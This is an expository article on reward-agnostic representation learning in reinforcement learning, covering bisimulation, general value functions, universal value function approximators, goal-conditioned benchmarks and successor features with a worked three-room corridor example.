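# Reward-agnostic representation learning: what agents built for many possible tasks must know about the world

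## Agents, rewards and abstractions that depend on the reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns from experience to choose actions that earn it reward. The reward is a number that defines the task. For example, a program that earns a point for every game it wins has the task of winning games. In most work the designers fix one reward before training starts. The agent then learns whatever helps it collect that reward and may ignore everything else about its surroundings.

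In reward-agnostic representation learning, the agent first gathers experience and builds internal descriptions of its environment (its representations), and only afterwards does someone give it a reward. Two central questions are whether an agent that can serve many tasks must hold knowledge of its world that belongs to no single task, and whether holding such knowledge makes its internal categories easier for people to recognise. Both answers depend heavily on which tasks the agent must be able to serve.

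### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, defines an MDP by five parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81.

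A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value function gives, for each starting state, the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it follows the policy from there on. A companion function, Q(s, a), fixes the first action as a and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the sum runs over all next states s′:

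V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent gets now plus the expected discounted value of the next state, provided that the agent takes the best action. Many real agents see only part of the state, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) builds the general theory around that harder case. Both questions arise even when the agent sees the whole state.

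An agent rarely knows the transition probabilities at first. A model-based agent estimates them from experience and uses the estimate to plan, for instance by simulating the results of each action. A model-free agent instead learns a policy or a value function directly from the rewards it receives. The choice matters most when the reward changes. In the Bellman equation, r and P are separate terms, so an agent with an estimate of P can put in a new r and plan again. V depends on both, so if an agent has stored only values, they still reflect the old reward. But learned models have a weakness that Park and Levine (2023) call "model exploitation" in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL*. A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it tends to find actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be good.

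The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its generated images look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves the agent's performance. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. For the two questions, "world model" has a narrower meaning, an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. The agent may store this approximation explicitly or only imply it through its behaviour, and in some settings an observer can recover it from behaviour alone.

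Removing the reward from an MDP leaves a controlled Markov process, which Park and Levine specify by its states, actions, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states. These determine what can happen and how likely each outcome is, but not which outcomes are desirable.

### A corridor with a lamp

In a small example, a corridor has three rooms in a row, A, B and C. The agent has two actions, "stay" and "right". "Right" moves it from A to B and from B to C, and leaves it in place if it is already in C. A lamp is visible from every room. At each step a fair coin flip determines whether the lamp will be on or off at the next step, whatever the agent does. A state consists of the agent's room and whether the lamp is on, so there are six states. At every step the agent receives a reward that depends on its current room and, in some tasks, also on the lamp.

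In the task "reach C", the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step in C and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, an agent in C collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. From B it gets nothing now and reaches C at the next step, so B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. By the same reasoning A is worth 8.1, and the lamp affects none of these values.

If the task is instead to "be in B while the lamp is on", with a reward of 1 for each step that meets this description, the best policy is to go to B and stay there. In B, the agent earns 1 now if the lamp is on and nothing if it is off, and it earns 0.5 on average at each future step. B is therefore worth 5.5 with the lamp on and 4.5 with the lamp off.

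| Reward | Value of each state (γ = 0.9) | States the agent may merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in C | A 8.1; B 9; C 10 | Lamp on and lamp off, in every room (three groups left) |
| 1 in B while the lamp is on | A 4.5; B with lamp on 5.5; B with lamp off 4.5; C 0 | Lamp on and lamp off, in A and in C only (four groups left) |
| 0 everywhere | 0 in every state | All six (one group left) |

### What a single reward lets an agent forget

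The last column of the table applies bisimulation, a standard test for whether states can be merged safely. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) defines two states as bisimilar when every action yields the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading from either one into each group of merged states. The second condition makes merging safe beyond the immediate reward, because the two states then have the same future when it is described in terms of groups.

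This kind of grouping is a reward-relative abstraction, which keeps only the distinctions that matter for one reward. For the task "reach C", the two states of room B can be grouped because neither gives any reward and both lead to the same rooms. If the task in the same corridor is instead "be in B while the lamp is on", they cannot be grouped, because one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.

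In the bottom row of the table, every state has zero reward, so bisimulation merges all six states and the agent may forget even which room it is in. Bisimulation preserves nothing here even though it is the strictest of the usual kinds of state merging. The same problem arises in practice. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that bisimulation methods may struggle when rewards are sparse or when the agent must learn its abstraction without them. An agent that learns before it has a reward therefore needs another criterion for distinguishing states.

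Tests looser than bisimulation differ on whether the agent can ignore the lamp. Walsh and colleagues order five kinds of abstraction by what each preserves: the one-step model (as bisimulation does), the values of all policies, the best policy's values for every action, the best action together with its value, or the best action alone. In the task "be in B while the lamp is on", the agent should go to B and stay there whether or not the lamp is lit, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action can drop the lamp. The other four must keep it because the value of being in B depends on it. Saying that the agent "cannot forget" the lamp therefore means that it must be able to predict its reward. Walsh and colleagues also show why preserving only the best action is risky. In a grid world whose variables included a colour and a counter, that abstraction kept just one coordinate of the agent's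 position, and planning with it produced a policy that was not optimal in the full problem.

A slight change to the corridor makes even the choice of action depend on the lamp. Suppose the lamp keeps its setting nine times in ten, and C always gives a reward of 0.6, while B gives 1 when the lamp is on. The agent in B should then stay while the lamp is on and leave for C when it goes off. Whether a distinction affects the best action therefore depends on the transition probabilities as well as the reward.

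The lamp also shows the difference between being irrelevant and being outside the agent's control. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) studies environments whose state has one part that the agent's actions influence and an exogenous part that they don't. In one example, a reservoir operator decides how much water to release, while the weather determines how much flows in. The operator can't control the inflow but still has to take it into account. Assuming the agent already knows how its actions affect the rest of the state, the paper's algorithms need no deliberate exploration to learn the exogenous part, because the agent observes it whatever it does.

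Exact bisimilarity is rare outside toy problems, so researchers also measure how far two states are from it. Rosas bounds the resulting error in value by the sum of two terms, one for imperfect learning within the merged problem and one for the merging itself, divided by 1 − γ. If the "reach C" task also gives a bonus of 0.01 for being in B while the lamp is on, merging the two states of B misstates a reward by at most 0.01. With perfect learning, the bound then allows an error of 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 in a value of about 9, which most designers would gladly accept in order to ignore the lamp.

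### From one task to a family of tasks

An agent's task family is the set of rewards or goals it must be prepared for. Park and Levine write it as a list of reward functions over the same controlled Markov process, and the agent is given these functions only after its preparation ends. In Zhu's notation, too, the reward has a task label, while the transition probabilities depend on the environment and have no task label.

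No agent serves "any task" without qualification, because the phrase always means any task in some family. In the corridor, consider every reward that depends on the room alone. That family has infinitely many members, and an agent can serve them all with three groups of states and no record of the lamp. Add the single task "be in B while the lamp is on" and it needs four groups. If the family contains every possible reward on the six states, it can merge nothing. The number of tasks matters much less than the distinctions they draw between them. (Value equivalence carries the same thought over to models, and treats two of them as interchangeable if they give the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and functions.)

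Walsh and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm. It takes a sample of source tasks, works out which features of the state each one needs, and keeps a feature for future tasks if any of the source tasks needed it. Their guarantees hold when the sample is large. With a small sample, or an unusual new task, the features the algorithm keeps may not be enough to find the best policy.

An abstraction learned without a reward can still discard things that a later task needs. Park and Levine's method restricts the agent, before it has a task, to actions whose results a model can predict well. This makes the model more reliable but limits what the agent can do, so the agent will do worse on a later task that requires one of the excluded actions.

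The first question should therefore be more specific. For which families of tasks must an agent keep knowledge of its world that no single task would require, and does that knowledge amount to a world model?

### Content, encoding and what makes an abstraction alien

Whether people can make sense of what an agent represents can depend on how the information is encoded as well as what information is kept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a representation, meaning the distinctions it keeps, from its encoding, the format in which it keeps them. The paper illustrates content with a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is no use to the rat when it is looking for food, but becomes useful if it wants a good place to climb out. The paper's example for encoding is the eye. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify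 an object, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple readout, such as a weighted sum of neural activity, can recover what the object is.

Two agents in the corridor can store the same content in different forms. One might store the room in one slot of its memory and the lamp in another, while the other might number the six states from 1 to 6 in an arbitrary order. Both keep every distinction between the states, but a person who sees the number 4 learns nothing about the lamp without knowing which state it stands for.

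*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* contains an early statement of the worry about alien abstractions. It describes how Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks, saw the safety of artificial general intelligence. From comparing actual image-recognition networks, Olah had noticed that stronger ones tended to have clearer concepts than weaker ones, and expected this to continue up to roughly human level. Olah conjectured that beyond that point the concepts would remain crisp but become "quite alien".

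Later writers picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) stresses that humans and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and proposes new words to communicate them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates the unfamiliar machine concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation from those that remain effectively untranslatable, which it calls "alien concepts".

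That definition is too strict for most experiments, because it is hard to show that a concept will resist every future explanation. Under a more practical definition, an abstraction is alien to the degree that people have trouble mapping it onto their own concepts. The second row of the corridor table contains a mild example. An agent that grouped states purely by their value would put room A together with room B when the lamp is off, because both are worth 4.5. Few people would think of that category unprompted, but it has a simple explanation: in each of these states the agent earns nothing now and can be in B at the next step.

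A wider task family directly affects the content of an agent's representation, meaning which distinctions it keeps. It gives the agent a reason to keep room and lamp separate where a single reward would have let it blur them. If people care about the same distinctions, the agent's categories move closer to theirs, but a family of rewards that no person would think of could just as well push the agent toward distinctions that no person draws. Encoding is a separate matter, because the agent that numbers the six states arbitrarily can serve every reward on them as well as the agent with the tidier encoding. The second question therefore has two parts: whether serving many tasks brings the agent's distinctions closer to human ones, and whether anything then leads the agent to encode them in a form people can read.

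## General value functions and universal value function approximators

An agent can prepare for many tasks by learning many value functions instead of one. It can learn them separately, as a list of predictions called general value functions, or together, as a universal value function approximator, which is a single function that takes the goal as one of its inputs. Researchers had built both by 2015, and most of today's goal-reaching agents use some version of the universal approximator.

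### The parts of a general value function

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, observed that the mathematics of ordinary value functions works for any signal, not just reward. Their general value function (GVF) has four parts, and the designer is free to choose all of them:

- a policy π, the behaviour that the prediction is about;
- a signal r(s), the number to add up at each step (later papers call it the cumulant);
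- a termination function γ(s), where 1 − γ(s) is the probability that the sum stops on arrival in state s;
- a terminal signal z(s), a last number to add when the sum stops.

The GVF is the expected total if the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows π:

q(s, a) = E[ r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T) ]

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the states that follow, and T is the step at which the sum stops. With a constant γ of 0.9, the sum has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step, which on average has the same effect as discounting by 0.9. An ordinary value function is the GVF whose signal, termination rule and terminal signal are those of the task.

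When a GVF terminates, only the sum stops, and the agent carries on as before. In a game where the real reward comes from winning, a GVF with a signal of 1 per move and no terminal signal predicts how many moves are left. Different GVFs can use different termination rules for the same world. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a runner's spouse cares less about when the race ends than about when the runner comes home for dinner.

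A GVF need not involve any choice of action. In machine maintenance, for example, *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) uses one GVF to predict how much longer a machine will last and others to predict the probability of each kind of failure.

### Horde: many predictions from one robot

The Horde system learns many GVFs at once, assigning each to a small learner that Sutton and colleagues call a demon. A prediction demon estimates what would happen under a given policy. A control demon learns to maximise its signal, so its policy is to take the action with the highest current estimate.

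The demons learn about many policies, but the robot can follow only one at a time, so Horde relies on off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from actions that another policy chose. After each step, every demon moves its old estimate towards the signal just received plus its estimate for the new state. It passes part of this correction back to earlier steps, in proportion to how likely its own policy was to take the actions the robot took. If the robot does something that the demon's policy would never do, later corrections don't reach the steps before that action. All the demons use the same fixed features of the sensor readings, and the amount of computation per step stays constant over time.

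Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. One demon predicted how long the robot could drive forward before it reached a wall. Its policy was "always drive forward", its signal was 1 per step, and its sum stopped when the front infrared reading passed a threshold. The robot switched between driving forward, reversing and resting, but the demon still learned to predict the time accurately. Another demon predicted how long the spinning robot would take to stop. The researchers ran the robot on carpet, then held it off the ground, then put it on a wooden floor, and the predictions adjusted each time.

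The next experiment tested control. The robot spun at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, while eight control demons learned to maximise eight different sensor readings. All eight learned to perform almost as well as possible. A single demon that steered the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so training the eight one after another would have taken about twice as long as training them together. In the last experiment, the robot wandered around a pen for 61,200 steps, or roughly eight and a half hours. A demon then learned from the recording how to maximise the front light sensor. When the demon took control, the robot typically turned straight towards the light and drove to it.

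These experiments measured learning in at most eight demons, although Horde could run thousands in real time on a laptop. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), White, Modayil and Sutton write that they had since learned thousands of accurate predictions on a robot, but about only one policy at a time, a restriction they now aimed to remove.

### Predictions as knowledge

Sutton and colleagues looked beyond robot control and proposed that value functions could be extended into "a theory of all world knowledge". They argued that knowledge expressed as a prediction is accurate to the extent that it matches what happens, which a robot can check with its own sensors, without human labels. Logical rules can express a great deal but are hard to learn from sensor data. Tables of transition probabilities are easier to learn, but it may take a lot of computation to derive from them a fact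 such as "if I keep moving, I will bump into something within a few seconds", which a GVF expresses directly.

Demons can also use one another's predictions. For example, one demon might measure how near the robot is to an obstacle by learning the chance of a bump within a few seconds of random movement. Another could use that estimate as its terminal signal to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle after following a wall to its end.

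Critics within the same line of research doubt that this is enough. *Making Meaning* (2019) argues that such predictions lack generality and so have no meaning independent of other processes. It suggests that agents could supply the generality by using predictions to build models of their environment. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) separates the settings that determine what a prediction is about from those that determine how the agent learns it, and asks how to judge which predictions count as knowledge. Accuracy alone is not a sufficient test, because a demon that predicts a constant signal will be perfectly accurate but useless.

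The most serious objection is that someone must choose the questions. On the Critterbot, the researchers picked the eight sensors to maximise and designed the features from which every demon learned. Choosing the signals amounts to choosing a task family, so the list of GVFs can only be as general as its designer makes it.

One response is to let the agent find its own questions. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) describes an agent that learns which signals to predict based on whether predicting them helps with its main task. The designer no longer has to choose the questions, but they again depend on a single reward. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) instead bases the questions on objects in the agent's images, which assumes that objects are the right things to ask about. So far, every method of automating the choice has needed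 some standard for what makes a good question.

### One function for every goal

A list of GVFs also wastes effort, because the values for reaching two neighboring spots in a room are similar, yet separate demons learn them independently. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaces the list with one function V(s, g), called a UVFA, which estimates the value of state s for an agent that pursues goal g as well as possible. In most of the paper's experiments, a goal is a state to reach. The agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching it, which ends the task, and nothing before then.

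The network has two streams. One turns the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and the other turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The value estimate is usually the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Schaul and colleagues train the network in two stages.

In the first stage they lay out known values in a table, with one row for each state and one column for each goal. For the three-room corridor, with rooms as goals and γ = 0.9, the table would be:

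| State | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, lamp on or off | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| In B, lamp on or off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In C, lamp on or off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros are there because the agent can't move left. The next step is to factorise the table, which means finding a list of n numbers for each row and each column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list is as close as possible to the entry where they meet. A small n makes this a "low-rank" factorisation, and it forces rows with similar values to have similar lists. The full corridor table has six rows, one per state, but three numbers per state are enough to reproduce it exactly because the lamp doesn't affect the values.

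The factorisation does not use descriptions of the states or goals. In the second stage, the φ network learns to produce each row's numbers from a description of the state, and the ψ network learns to produce each column's numbers from a description of the goal. A UVFA can generalise to a new goal, which has no column in the table, because the ψ network can produce numbers for it from its description. In a small two-room world, two-stage training was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once.

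### Goals outside the training set

Schaul and colleagues tested UVFAs on goals left out of training. Some tests used Lava World, a small grid with tiles that kill the agent. They scored policies from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for the best possible.

| Test | Training goals | New goals | Result on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-room Lava World | Half of all states | The other half | Useful policies |
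| Four-room grid | Goals in three rooms | Goals in the fourth room | Policy quality 24% ± 8% |
| Three-room Lava World, values from Horde demons | 12 | 25 | Squared error 0.4, against 0.6 on the training goals |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, reaching pellets | 29 | 5 | Value maps similar to those of demons trained on these goals |

The two grid tests show the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. When the training goals were a random half of all states, every new goal had similar training goals nearby. In the four-room test, no training goal was in the fourth room, and performance was much closer to random than to optimal. The agent did even this well partly because it had already met the states of the fourth room and its two streams shared their early layers. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, say that a UVFA's ability to generalise relies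 on the network's interpolation power.

The number of training goals an agent needs depends on how well they cover the space. Ma, Wen and Bengio (2018), in *Universal Successor Representations for Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained a related network in a four-room grid with 48 available training goals and 16 new ones. Training on 20 goals worked about as well as training on 40. An agent trained on one goal learned new goals more slowly than an agent that started from scratch.

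A collection of GVFs has no prediction for a new question until a new demon has learned it. A UVFA returns a number for any goal, but that number doesn't show whether the goal was close to the training set or far outside it.

### When the lamp has to be represented

The corridor shows how little of the world either design may need to keep. Consider a GVF with γ = 0.9 whose signal is 1 whenever the coin-flip lamp is on. Horde's sum starts at the next step, and the coin flips decide that step and all later ones. The correct prediction is therefore 5 in every state, and a demon can make it without any information about the lamp. (Room B was worth more with the lamp on in the earlier example only because that calculation counted the current step's reward.)

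If the lamp instead keeps its setting nine times in ten, the prediction becomes about 6.4 when the lamp is on and 3.6 when it is off, so the demon has to represent the lamp's setting. A signal about the lamp requires the agent to track the lamp only if the lamp's present setting helps to predict the signal's future. Schaul and colleagues give the example, in slides on their paper, of predicting how much brighter it will get if the agent presses the light switch. If the corridor had a switch, the agent would also need to know which actions affect the lamp.

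A UVFA whose goals name only a room never has to record the lamp. If the goals also name the lamp's state, as in "in C with the lamp on", the table has six columns, but with a fair coin they form three identical pairs. Each column is an old one multiplied by about 0.91 to account for the wait until the coin falls the right way. Three numbers per state are still enough, and neither stream has to record the lamp. With the longer-lasting lamp, an agent in C with the goal "in C with the lamp on" has a value of about 0.95 if the lamp is on and 0.53 if it is off, so both streams must record the lamp. The best action is still to go to C and wait, whether the lamp is on or off.

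Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe each goal by its "temporal distance" from every state, which in a deterministic world is the length of the shortest path. They prove that this description is enough for reaching every goal optimally, and that two observations of the same underlying state get the same description, so irrelevant noise drops out. In the corridor, the lamp counts as noise only if the definition of success excludes it, as when success means being in the right room. If success also requires the right lamp setting, the distances still depend on the lamp, even if a fair coin sets it, because an agent that already meets the goal has a value of 1, while an agent in the right room with the wrong lamp setting has a value of about 0.82.

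Reaching a state is also a narrow kind of task. Under the earlier reward of 0.6 for each step in C and 1 for each step in B with the lamp on, the agent must weigh one place against another, and no single goal expresses that. Successor features, which predict sums of future features, can cover rewards of this kind.

### Testing goal-reaching agents

A goal-conditioned agent has a policy that takes a goal as an input. Many researchers now train such agents offline, from recordings that contain no rewards. The algorithm uses states from the recordings as goals, often states reached later in the same run.

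*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that many of these papers now use. It has eight types of simulated environment, including mazes, object manipulation and drawing, with 85 datasets and six reference algorithms. The agent receives a full state as its goal, even where success depends only on its position. A variant supplies only the coordinates that matter, so researchers can measure how much the irrelevant detail lowers performance.

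The 2024 results fell sharply as tasks got longer. The best algorithm brought a simulated four-legged robot to its goal in 91% of trials in a large maze and 65% in a giant one. When the recordings of the giant maze contained only short trips, which the agent had to join together, the best result was 2%. No algorithm succeeded in arranging four cubes. Randomness also lowered success rates. Quasimetric RL, which learns shortest-path distances, guided a point through a large maze in 86% of trials, but through a similar maze with random teleporters in only 4%. Methods that assume deterministic dynamics tend to assume the agent can count on a lucky teleport. An agent can therefore use a table of distances to reach every goal in one environment and still lack the transition probabilities it would need in another.

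*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports large gains on long tasks from a method that repeatedly halves a recorded path, down to single steps. The method learns the values of the short pieces first, then multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. Reversing that order cut success in the giant humanoid maze from 93% to 18%. On five of the hardest tasks, with datasets of up to a billion steps, the method averaged 64% success, against 55% for the best earlier method. With eight cubes, it succeeded only 5% of the time, while a method that breaks tasks into subgoals reached 15%. The multiplication also assumes deterministic dynamics, so random teleporters remain a problem.

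It is less clear that agents need better descriptions of their goals. The dual goal paper reported improvements across 20 OGBench tasks. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) then replaced the agent's learned distances with exact ones in several mazes. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, and the other three did not consistently favor either kind of distance. When added noise made the distances to far-off goals useless, success fell by only about 5 or 6 percentage points.

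Changing how the agent's own position was encoded did help. When Sakib and colleagues added sine and cosine functions of the coordinates to the input, one algorithm's success rate in the large ant maze rose from 32% to 84%. The coordinates were already in the input, so the improvement came from the encoding rather than from new information about the maze.

### Very deep goal-reaching networks

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested goal-reaching agents with networks of up to 1,024 layers. Reinforcement-learning networks usually have two to five. The agents explored without demonstrations, and their only reward was for reaching the goals they were given.

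In one version of contrastive reinforcement learning, the network that estimates value (the critic) is given a state, an action and several possible future states, and learns to pick out the one that came later in the same run. As in a UVFA, one stream encodes the state and action while another encodes the goal. The score is higher when the two outputs are closer together, and the policy learns to choose actions that score well.

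Increasing the network's depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by 2 to 50 times, depending on the task. Performance often jumped at particular depths. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In a maze, an agent with a 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall in its way.

The critics also differed in what they had learned about the maze. In one test, the robot had to move away from the goal at first to get round a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even when the wall blocked the way, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the route round it. The deep network had apparently learned the layout without being trained to model the maze. This single visualised example doesn't show that every successful agent must learn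 the layout, a question addressed by theorems about goal-conditioned agents.

Deeper networks also helped agents reach unseen goals. Wang and colleagues trained agents only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on longer trips around a wall. The 4-layer agents reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away, while the 64-layer agents sometimes reached the farthest. But depth could not make up for missing experience, as deep and shallow learners did about equally badly when a shallow agent collected the data. Depth also had little benefit on OGBench, where the data are fixed in advance.

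Later work suggests that depth is only one way to get these gains. *ANCRe* (2026) changes how a network's layers connect, and its 16-layer network matched or beat a standard 64-layer one. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trains on sequences of three actions instead of single actions, and its 2-layer network performed about as well as a standard 16-layer one in a hard maze.

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* that contrastive training spreads states too evenly and pushes similar ones apart. They instead train a critic to predict when the agent will reach the goal and stay there. Their method matched the deep contrastive agents at manipulation and kept the robot at its goal 2 to 8 times as long as they did in long-distance movement tasks.

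## Successor features and the reuse of old policies

Some tasks weigh several things against each other, such as collecting one kind of object while avoiding another. An agent can prepare for these tasks by predicting how much of each thing its policies will bring. When a task arrives, the agent multiplies each predicted amount by what that thing is worth in that task and adds up the results. The predictions do not involve reward, so they stay valid when the reward changes.

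### Counting future visits

Peter Dayan introduced the simplest version in 1993 under the name "successor representation". It is a table for one fixed policy, with a row and a column for each state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted number of steps that the agent can expect to spend in s′ if it starts in s and follows the policy. *Reward Bases* writes the table as a sum:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

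T holds the policy's one-step transition probabilities, and T² gives the probability of being in each state two steps from now. I has 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and it counts the present step. (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, start the count at the next step instead, which changes the numbers but not the method.)

The three-room corridor is small enough to work out by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose γ is 0.5 instead of 0.9, there is no lamp, and the policy is always to move right. An agent that starts in A spends the present step there, which counts as 1, the next step in B, which counts as 0.5, and every later step in C, which adds 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5.

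| Starting room | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Value if C pays 1 | Value if B pays 1 and C pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |

Calculating the last two columns requires no further learning. For the second reward, room A is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The agent can fill in the table without knowing T. After each step from s to s′, it moves row s towards a target, which is a row with 1 in the column for s and 0 elsewhere, plus γ times row s′. A step from A to B gives the target (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 0.5, 0.5), which is the correct row for A. This is the usual way of learning a value function, applied to a whole row at once.

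### From states to features

A table with a column for every state is impractical when the states are camera images. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a short list of features, φ, which describe what happens at each step. They assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

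The dot stands for a dot product, as in a UVFA, and the weights w define the task. In a factory whose production line stays the same while prices vary, φ could count the goods produced and w could list the day's prices. For an animal, the weights on food and water could change with hunger and thirst.

The successor features (SFs) of a policy π are the expected discounted sum of all future features, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π:

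ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

Since the reward at each step is φ · w, the value of the policy is ψ(s, a) · w. The SFs also satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, π(s′)) ]

An agent can therefore learn successor features with any method that learns values. When each state has its own feature, they reduce to Dayan's table, except that they also depend on the first action.

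Each entry of ψ is a general value function whose signal is one feature. Barreto and colleagues point out that this suggests predicting signals from which later rewards can be assembled. The designer still chooses the signals, but that choice is now tied to an explicit family of tasks, made up of every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. To take on a new task in the family, the agent needs only the weights w, which someone can supply directly or the agent can estimate by fitting φ · w to a sample of rewards.

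### Choosing among old policies

SFs give the value of an old policy on a new task, but the old policy may be bad at that task. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) is a way of doing better with several old policies. In each state, the agent asks what every available action would be worth if it followed each of the old policies afterwards. It takes the action with the highest answer:

π(s) = the action a that maximises the largest of Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a), …, Qₙ(s, a)

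Here Qᵢ is the value of old policy i on the new task, which the agent gets from ψᵢ · w. Barreto and colleagues proved that if every estimated Qᵢ is within ε of its true value, the new policy satisfies, in every state and for every action,

Q(s, a) ≥ the largest Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

If the value estimates are exact, the new policy does at least as well as the best old one from every starting point. An agent following an old policy can always continue with it, so switching to an action with a higher estimated value under any of the old policies can't lower its expected return, and neither can switching again at the next step. Errors weaken this guarantee because the agent may choose an action whose value is overestimated. With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the new policy's expected return could be as much as 2 below that of the best old policy.

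Suppose that the agent in the corridor knows "always stay" and "always right", and that only room B pays a reward, of 1 per step. With γ = 0.5, the action values are:

| First action | If it then always stays | If it then always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| In A, stay | 0 | 0.25 |
| In A, go right | 1 | 0.5 |
| In B, stay | 2 | 1.5 |
| In B, go right | 1 | 1 |

In room A the highest number is 1, for going right, and in room B it is 2, for staying. GPI therefore produces the policy "go right, then stay in B", which differs from both old policies. Starting from A, it is worth 1, compared with 0 for "always stay" and 0.5 for "always right".

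This corridor is too small to show why several policies are useful, since improving either old policy alone would give the same result. Barreto and colleagues note that GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement whenever one old policy looks best in every state. Having several policies helps when different ones look best in different states.

### How far a new task can be from the old ones

The GPI theorem compares the new policy only with old ones, which might all be poor. Barreto and colleagues also bounded the distance from the best possible policy, assuming that each old policy was optimal for its own task. If w describes the new task and wⱼ the old task j, the loss in value is at most

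2 / (1 − γ) × ( φ_max × the smallest distance ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

The distance ‖w − wⱼ‖ measures how much the new weights differ from those of the most similar old task. φ_max is the largest size the feature list can have, and converts a difference in weights into a difference in reward per step. ε is again the error in the estimated values. The factor 2 / (1 − γ) appears because small mistakes at each step can add up over the whole future.

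In the corridor, let the features record which room the agent is in, so that φ_max is 1, and let the old task be "reach C", for which "always right" is optimal. If the new task gives a reward of 1 in C and 0.1 in B, the weights differ by 0.1 and the loss is at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The actual loss is zero, because going to C is still best. If the new task rewards only B, the weights differ by about 1.41 and the bound is 5.7, which is uninformative because no policy in this corridor can collect more than 2. At γ = 0.9, the weight difference is multiplied by 20 instead of 4, so the bound is useful only when the old task is very close to the new one.

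An agent could in principle learn tasks whose weights are spaced closely enough across the whole range to guarantee good performance on every new task. Barreto and colleagues describe this as building a library of skills. However, the number of tasks needed rises steeply with the number of features.

### Navigation and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated world of four rooms containing twelve objects of three classes. The agent had to collect the valuable objects, avoid the harmful ones and reach a goal in the farthest room. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers set a new task by drawing a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, for 250 tasks in all. The SF agent stored a new set of predictions for each task and chose its actions by GPI.

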